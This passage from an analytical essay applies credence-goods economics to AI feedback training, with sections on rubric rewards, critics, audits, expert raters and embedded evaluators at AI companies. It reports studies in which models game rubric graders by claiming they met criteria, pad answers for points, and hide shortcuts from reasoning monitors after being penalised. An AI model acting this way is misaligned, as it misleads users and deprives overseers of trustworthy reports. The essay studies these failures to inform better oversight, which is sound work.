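| Regret rate | 64 per cent | 23 per cent |

The first row shows that people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart when they first rated them. Buying an unsuitable product counts as −1 and buying nothing as 0, so customers of the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing.

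This is a large gain on an experience quality, though in a very simple market. Credence qualities are harder to check. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable television never found out. The woman with the sore knee likewise never learns how her knee would have done with strengthening exercises.

A simulation can supply the missing comparison, and *RLHS* also trained a chatbot with full information about the products. A shop has a table of every product's features, but no comparable table exists for knee problems. If the model that simulates outcomes leaves out the benefit of exercises, its simulated patients will recover just as well without them. This error doesn't depend on what the chatbot says, so it doesn't reward deception, but it still rewards the wrong advice.

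### Scoring a list of qualities

A rubric can check for a credence quality, such as the missing exercises, because expert knowledge is used to write its criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) helped establish the usual method, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the criteria an answer meets.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), this method raised a small model's score on a writing test from 49 to 65 out of 100, and on difficult science questions from 41 to 45. In medicine, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that doctors had written and that were not used in training. An AI graded the answers on both sets of criteria, so the fall isn't due to a different judge.

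After training, the model's answers were four times as long. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. A model earns points for each criterion it meets, however easy, so it can miss the important decision and make up the points on easier criteria, such as reminding the user to drink water.

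The researchers could see this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Economists would call the needless test overtreatment, and the rubric hardly affects it. Any developer could run the same experiment on a rubric for a tiny fraction of the cost of training.

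The proposed remedy keeps the criteria but groups them, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the earlier rubric for the sore knee, an answer without exercises earned 9 of 14 points. If exercises (5 points) and recovery time (3 points) formed one group, the same answer would earn 6, because it would no longer get points for describing the recovery while omitting the treatment. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

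With both changes, the model scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the doctors'. Grouping without changing the wording recovered about a third of the loss, whereas shortening the answers by 42 per cent recovered almost none. The untrained model still scored higher on the doctors' criteria. Its answers were cautious and left out most of what the detailed criteria required.

### Gaming the grader and gaming the list

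A model can also earn points for criteria it hasn't met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with a weak AI grader and had three stronger models check the grader's marks. Early in training, all three rejected 39 per cent of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. By the end, they rejected 65 per cent. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The weak grader's most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the model had met only one part.

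*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that some answers earned points by declaring that they were correct or met the rubric. This resembles overcharging for a credence good. The paper's stricter grader must quote the text that satisfies each criterion, which makes an unsupported claim easier to reject.

Better grading doesn't help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the better grader, then asked the three strong models to compare its medical answers with those it gave before training. The strong models preferred the new answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual accuracy fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

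About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and less than 9 per cent went to being correct or leaving something out. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a physiotherapist writing a rubric can list what good advice about a knee should contain, but not every false sentence that might appear in it.

### Critics and debate

An AI critic reads an answer and describes its faults, including ones that nobody listed in advance. The rater considers these objections before choosing. For the sore knee, the critic might point out that answer A omits strengthening exercises and cite a medical guideline that recommends them. This rater can then judge what was a credence quality, by rereading the answer to confirm the omission and opening the guideline to confirm the recommendation.

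In a debate, two models defend different answers and attack each other's arguments before a judge decides. Each model is meant to expose its opponent's false claims that the judge would otherwise accept. In an early test in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people judge questions about stories they couldn't read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate between models that had the text, and 60 per cent of the time without any help. The experiment didn't train a model on the judges' verdicts.

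Critics bring their own biases. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared answers from before and after rubric training without seeing any rubric:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Science | 1 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Writing | 0 per cent | 1 per cent |

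On science, choosing a different judge would have reversed the developer's conclusion. These judges gave only a preference, so their disagreement is weaker evidence about critics that name particular faults. A rater can check those faults, for example by looking up a guideline, but has no way to check an overall opinion.

This check still fails if the critic can't detect the fault. If neither the chatbot nor its critic has learned that exercises help, their agreement will only make the rater more confident. Rewarding critics for convincing raters could also train them to invent plausible faults, for the same reasons that feedback training favours plausible answers.

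### When a penalty makes cheating harder to see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures for that run. Talk of shortcuts, measured by words associated with cheating, fell by 61 per cent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

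*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage, which also describes a comparable run without this exposure of the reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

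The software agent that Lang and colleagues described learned to switch off error messages for a similar reason. A sign of a fault stops being reliable once training rewards the absence of that sign. Developers can still use a model's reasoning to find which tests it is cheating on, and then fix those tests.

### Whether neglect moves to the next quality

These results seem to support the general objection that each new check only moves the neglect to whatever remains unmeasured. Rubrics made answers more complete but less accurate, and the penalty at Google reduced mentions of shortcuts but not their use.

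Better checks can still improve answers overall, however, so losses do not always cancel gains. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, rubric training with the cheap grader lowered overall quality by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on scientific ones. With the better grader, it fell by only 0.95 and 0.31. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the criteria improved both medical scores compared with ordinary rubric training. A model trained with the *RLHS* method only on shopping conversations improved from 0.44 to 0.50 on a separate test of false statements, while the version trained on immediate ratings slipped to 0.43.

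The losses also follow a pattern that multitask theory predicts. Conciseness suffered most under rubrics, and making an answer more complete usually makes it longer. Accuracy may have suffered because every added claim is another chance to be wrong. A developer who adds a criterion can therefore guess which qualities it will reduce, and measure those.

The developer has to keep some checks out of training to notice such a loss. The damage to the medical answers was visible only because training hadn't used the doctors' criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends a similar check on graders. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model from a different family marks the same answers as the training grader, and a widening gap between their marks is a warning. A held-out check becomes less independent if the developer keeps choosing whichever version of the model scores best on it, but choosing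 this way puts much less optimization pressure on the check than using it as the reward would.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Training on evaluations often relies on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. A Sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. If the assumption held for every task, raters could supervise models that outperform them.

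John Wentworth argues that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. In his example, adding a second hose to a one-hose air conditioner is easy, but to see that it needs one, a buyer has to know that the machine draws hot air into the house. A more extreme case comes from computer science. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Sudoku is a misleading guide because its rules define exactly what a correct answer is.

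Which side is right depends on what the checker has to establish:

| What the checker has to establish | Is checking easier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of a formal proof is valid | Yes | A program can check each step |
| Code gives the right output on known inputs | Yes | The checker only has to run it |
| An answer has a particular fault that a critic has named | Usually | The rater knows where to look |
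| Code has no security holes | Often not | The checker must rule out every hole, while a programmer can choose a simple design that avoids most of them |
| Advice leaves out nothing important | Seldom | The checker has to know what the best advice would contain |

The assumption is therefore safest for tasks with a complete test, and Wentworth's objection is strongest when the checker must show that nothing is wrong or missing. The objection also applies to rubrics, because noticing that a rubric lacks an important criterion may take more expertise than writing an answer that meets it.

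A critic helps most by turning the last question in the table into the third. A lay rater can answer "Does this answer leave out exercises?" much more easily than "Is anything missing?" If the critic finds nothing, the rater learns little unless someone has measured how often it catches real faults. Developers could measure this by planting faults in answers, as economists planted faults in cars to test garages.

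### The cost of checking and random audits

Mahmoud and colleagues note that the better grader cost substantially more to run, which is partly why cheap graders remain common. Their measure of cheating needed three leading models to judge every criterion. They also found a cheaper warning sign, which compares the probability the model assigns to its rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in view. It closely tracked the strong judges' scores without using them, so it could indicate when to stop training.

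Developers can also save money by checking a random sample. Suppose raters give 5 points to an honest report and 7 to one that also claims a test the model never ran. The developer audits a fraction *q* of the reports against a log of the model's actions, and deducts a penalty *F* for each false claim. Lying no longer pays on average when

$$7 - qF < 5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad qF > 2$$

With a penalty of 20 points, auditing slightly more than 10 per cent of reports is enough. If an audit costs $50, auditing a tenth of 10,000 reports costs $50,000, compared with $500,000 for all of them. A penalty of 40 points would halve that cost. But if auditors recognise only half of the false claims, they have to audit twice as many reports, and if they recognise none, no penalty will help.

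Large penalties may not work this way in practice. In a common training algorithm that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model writes several answers to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the reports in every group are honest, and the developer audits all the reports in some groups and none in the rest:

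| Group | Honest report, raw reward | False report, raw reward | Honest report, adjusted | False report, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not audited | 5 | 7 | −1 | +1 |
| Audited, penalty of 20 | 5 | −13 | +1 | −1 |
| Audited, penalty of 200 | 5 | −193 | +1 | −1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so the developer would have to audit more than half of the groups. Without that division, the threshold returns to 10 per cent.

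Random checks can also vary the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, which omits a random selection of the rubric's items at each training step, so the list keeps changing. This makes the rubric harder to game, but it still covers only what its author thought to include. An auditor who is free to look for any fault can go beyond the rubric, though for the sore knee, the auditor would need to know how to treat one.

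## Expert raters, auditors and second opinions

A developer that doesn't know how to treat a knee can pay an expert intermediary, a third party with the knowledge to judge hidden qualities on behalf of someone who can't. For a physiotherapist, the omission of strengthening exercises from the knee advice is a search quality, but whether the patient will recover is an experience quality even for her, because she has to wait for the result.

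A developer who hires an expert rater can't easily tell whether she read the answers carefully, so her judgment is itself a credence good.

### Where expertise makes a difference

For *GPQA*, a test of graduate-level science, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had experts write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field answered 65 per cent correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34 per cent correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question. A rater who can't find the right answer in half an hour is unlikely to recognise it in a few minutes, although rating an answer is a different task from finding one.

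Expertise adds less when quality is visible, so a developer gains little by paying specialists to judge a task such as summarising online posts. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to do this task. Their paid raters agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73 per cent.

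Medicine is more like the science questions. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, including deductions for what an answer should avoid. An AI grader applied the rubrics. To test the grader, physicians marked some of the same answers against criteria that many physicians shared. In five of seven subject areas, the grader matched physicians' marks better than the average physician did. That is reassuring about the grader, but it also means that doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

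Disagreement among raters isn't always a fault. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who provide evidence about a fact from raters who represent a population. Developers who want to know whether exercises help a sore knee should choose raters for their knowledge and treat agreement as a sign that they are converging on the truth. To learn whether people find a joke offensive, developers should ask a cross-section of the public, whose disagreement is part of the answer.

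A majority vote on a fact helps only if each rater is right more often than wrong. Three independent experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 78 per cent of the time. Three lay raters who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce one only 35 per cent of the time, so adding more of them makes a correct verdict less likely.

Coyne recommends that developers split ratings into separate dimensions and choose different raters for each. The earlier example of polish and accuracy gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose lay raters give accuracy no weight, experts give it full weight, and experts supply a fifth of the comparisons.

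| How the developer uses the experts | Effort on accuracy, out of 10 | True value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 0 | 6.32 |
| Pools their choices with the lay raters' | 0.4 | 7.44 |
| Uses them to train a separate score for accuracy | 5 | 8.94 |

The last row assumes that the experts' share of the comparisons is enough to teach a reward model to recognize accuracy, and that the developer then gives accuracy its proper weight. If both are true, the developer gets much more from the same hours of expert time by not asking them about layout.

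### A second garage

A driver who distrusts one garage can ask another. Asher Wolinsky's *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (1993) examined when second opinions keep experts honest. The earlier example of a garage that does only minor repairs comes from this line of argument. Such a garage has no reason to call a minor problem major, because it would lose the customer.

The threat of a second visit can also discipline a garage that does both kinds of repair. In the earlier market with liability but no verifiability, a garage earned 3 by treating a minor problem honestly and 7 by billing it as a major one. Suppose a share *s* of customers who hear that they have a major problem visit another garage, and switch if it disagrees. Let *d* be the chance that the second garage is dishonest too, in which case the customer gives up and goes back to the first. Honesty then pays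 if

$$3 > 7\,\bigl(1 - s(1-d)\bigr), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s(1-d) > \tfrac{4}{7}$$

If all the other garages are honest, 57 per cent of customers must get a second opinion to make cheating unprofitable for a garage. If a quarter of the others are dishonest, the figure rises to 76 per cent. If more than 43 per cent are dishonest, cheating is profitable even when every customer gets a second opinion. Second opinions therefore work best in markets that are already fairly honest, but in a completely honest market nobody would pay for one.

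*Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) found that sellers in a laboratory market overtreated significantly less when customers could consult another seller. The field evidence is more limited, but the six German garages that overcharged had fewer competitors nearby.

### Paying one expert to diagnose and another to treat

Darby and Karni suggested in 1973 that an expert who can't sell the treatment has no reason to misreport the diagnosis. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, separating diagnosis from treatment works best when the two share little work. A pharmacist can fill a prescription without examining the patient again. But a mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault has already done much of the repair, and a second mechanic would have to repeat that work.

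The evidence from medicine mostly concerns drugs. The Japanese comparison of doctors who did and didn't sell drugs supports separating prescribing from dispensing, and so does a reform in Taiwan. In 1997, Taiwan began forbidding clinics to dispense drugs unless they had a pharmacist on site. Chou, Yip and colleagues, in *Impact of Separating Drug Prescribing and Dispensing on Provider Behaviour* (2003), found that prescriptions and drug spending fell at clinics without a pharmacist but not at clinics with one. A doctor who employs the pharmacist still profits from the sale, so the separation at those clinics was only nominal.

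An adviser can also profit from a sale made by someone else. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in India in which researchers posing as customers asked insurance agents for advice. The agents earned commissions from insurers, and in one setting only 5 per cent of their recommendations suited the customer. Telling customers about such a conflict may not help, because in other work that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, disclosure led advisers to give more biased advice and made clients less likely to reject it.

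Separating diagnosis from treatment may help even when diagnosis takes effort that nobody can observe. In a model by Bester and Dahm, an expert first tries the cheap treatment and, if that fails, must provide the expensive one free. The expert doesn't bear the cost of the customer's lost time, so no contract with a single expert gets the diagnosis right in every case. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that contracts with two experts can do so.

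A developer could try something similar by having one model decide how much work a question needs and another do the work. By analogy, training would not push the first model to recommend long answers if its reward didn't depend on the answer's length. This would reduce overtreatment most for questions whose difficulty is obvious. For a hard programming fault, finding out how much work is needed may be most of the work, as it is with the engine.

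### One model judging another

The cheapest second opinion on an AI answer comes from another AI model, such as a critic or a grader. This is like a driver getting a second opinion from another garage only if the two models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of benchmark results, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random mistakes on a question with four options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges tend to favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

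Suppose a judge misses 20 per cent of serious faults. Adding a second judge that is equally good should help, but how much depends on the overlap:

| Faults missed by the first judge that the second also misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent (independent mistakes) | 4 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 100 per cent (identical mistakes) | 20 per cent |

Agreement between the two judges would look as convincing in the last row as in the first, so a developer who wants an independent opinion has to measure the overlap, for example by planting known faults and counting how many both judges miss.

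Models trained by rival companies can share blind spots because they learned from much of the same text and developers often use one model's outputs to train another. If popular websites tell people with sore knees to rest, every model may have learned that advice. Human experts share blind spots too, since they go to the same schools and read the same journals. A physiotherapist is still useful as a second opinion because she has seen which patients got better, and not all of that knowledge is on the internet. Giving an AI judge evidence that the first model lacked, such as search results or a clinical guideline, might provide some of the same benefit.

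### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Expert intermediaries have their own customers to please. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution had to send the regulator a yearly audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the contract.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on this system with the regulator, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 factories and changed the rules for a random half:

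- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where honest mistakes would be unlikely to cluster. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a violation as compliance. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported truthfully for factories under the new rules but kept misreporting for those under the old ones, so lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

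The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report. This last result matters most for the question of what feedback training neglects, because it shows that an intermediary can improve a hidden quality as well as report on it, provided that somebody acts on the report.

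The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might have done little if auditors could still invent readings without being caught. Pollution is also easier to audit than advice, because an engineer can return and measure the same chimney again.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested an AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. The paper adds that the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model, and that the model may recognise that it is being tested.

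Two developers have since let evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Transluce's at OpenAI. METR's terms are as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and Transluce's are from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

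| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each member of staff |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
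| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and nothing may appear about unreleased models |

Both arrangements give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI's earlier terms did. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they found, and that it reviewed and approved what they published.

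In both columns, the company under examination still chooses its examiner, as the factories in Gujarat did. Refusing payment removes one motive for leniency, but an evaluator that hopes for better access next time still has some reason not to offend the company. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't settled. The risk of leniency here is an inference from the incentives, and none of these evaluators is known to have softened a finding.

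METR's first results from Anthropic suggest that when a reviewer gets more access, outsiders may be able to check less of its evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review and cut any part of it. They had read only the company's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more, including internal data on computing and staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

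METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR would probably not have published that if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

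*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and its office building also houses people from AI labs. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compared the evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss.

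OpenAI's arrangements have drawn criticism for their limits on access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's staff say unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. In early December, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that the limits might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models could act against users.

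The most obviously missing part of the Gujarat reform is the repeat measurement. Readers can't repeat METR's analysis without the redacted evidence. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can see what the public can't but belongs to the organisation under review. A closer equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be a regulator that assigned evaluators, paid them from a levy on developers and had a second team repeat part of their work. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

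Most of this work concerns deception, sabotage and dangerous capabilities, not whether a chatbot leaves exercises out of its advice. The work closest to feedback training examines the behaviour that rewards produce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, with access to versions of the model from different stages of training. The same access would let a physiotherapist compare the model's advice about knees before and after training.

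### Doctors checking an AI prescriber in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah puts experts between an AI system and its users, then gradually withdraws them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), an AI from the company Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions in October without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physician review loosens in three stages:

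| Patients | What the physician does | Whom a discovered mistake can help |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription in advance | This patient and later ones |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Later patients, and this one if the review is quick |
| After that | Reviews a weekly sample | Mostly later patients |

A clean record in the first stage would be encouraging but not conclusive. If the AI made a serious mistake in 3 per cent of cases, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 100 patients. With 500 patients, an error rate of about 0.6 per cent would give the same chance of a clean record. These error rates apply only if physicians recognise every mistake. If physicians notice only half, the rates double.

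Loosening review makes sense when mistakes are mild and show up quickly, and mistakes in treating acne fit that description better than most. The short list of treatments limits how much harm a wrong choice can do, just as a price ceiling limits what a hotel can charge for an add-on. Patients can also see whether their skin improves. They are less likely to learn that they had a different condition, or that a treatment not on the list would have worked better. The reviewing physician may be the only person who could notice those errors, and she can do so only if she has enough information about the patient to reach her own diagnosis, because the AI's summary alone only lets her check whether the prescription fits the summary.

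The weekly sample also has to be large enough to catch the fault. With 20 patients a week, a mistake that affects one patient in 100 would turn up about once every five weeks, and one that affects one in 10,000 about once every ten years. And if the company can choose the physician who does the checking, she has the same reason to report favorably as the auditors in Gujarat did.

### What no expert can yet recognise

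All these arrangements assume that some expert can recognise the hidden quality. In the 1990s, a surgeon might have recommended treating an arthritic knee by rinsing out the joint or smoothing the damaged cartilage. American surgeons performed more than 650,000 of these operations a year, and many patients said they felt better. In *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (2002), Moseley and colleagues gave 180 patients either a real operation or a sham one with only small cuts in the skin. Over two years, the real operations relieved pain no better than the sham.

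Before the trial, a second surgeon would often have agreed with the first, and an honest, independent auditor could have certified the advice. A rubric written by surgeons might have rewarded a chatbot for recommending the operation. The fault was a credence quality for surgeons as well as for patients. Surgeons could see that patients improved, but only a comparison with patients who didn't have the operation could show that they would have improved anyway.

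Experts may face this problem more often as models improve. In *HealthBench*, physicians could improve on answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models, but their edits to answers from the April 2025 models no longer raised the scores. The criteria may not have captured everything the physicians improved. But a doctor who can't improve an answer may also struggle to tell which of two such answers is better, and her choice could then depend on layout and tone, like a lay rater's.

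Evaluators inside AI companies have already run into a version of this limit. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Better access had given METR the evidence, but neither group had an established way to interpret it.
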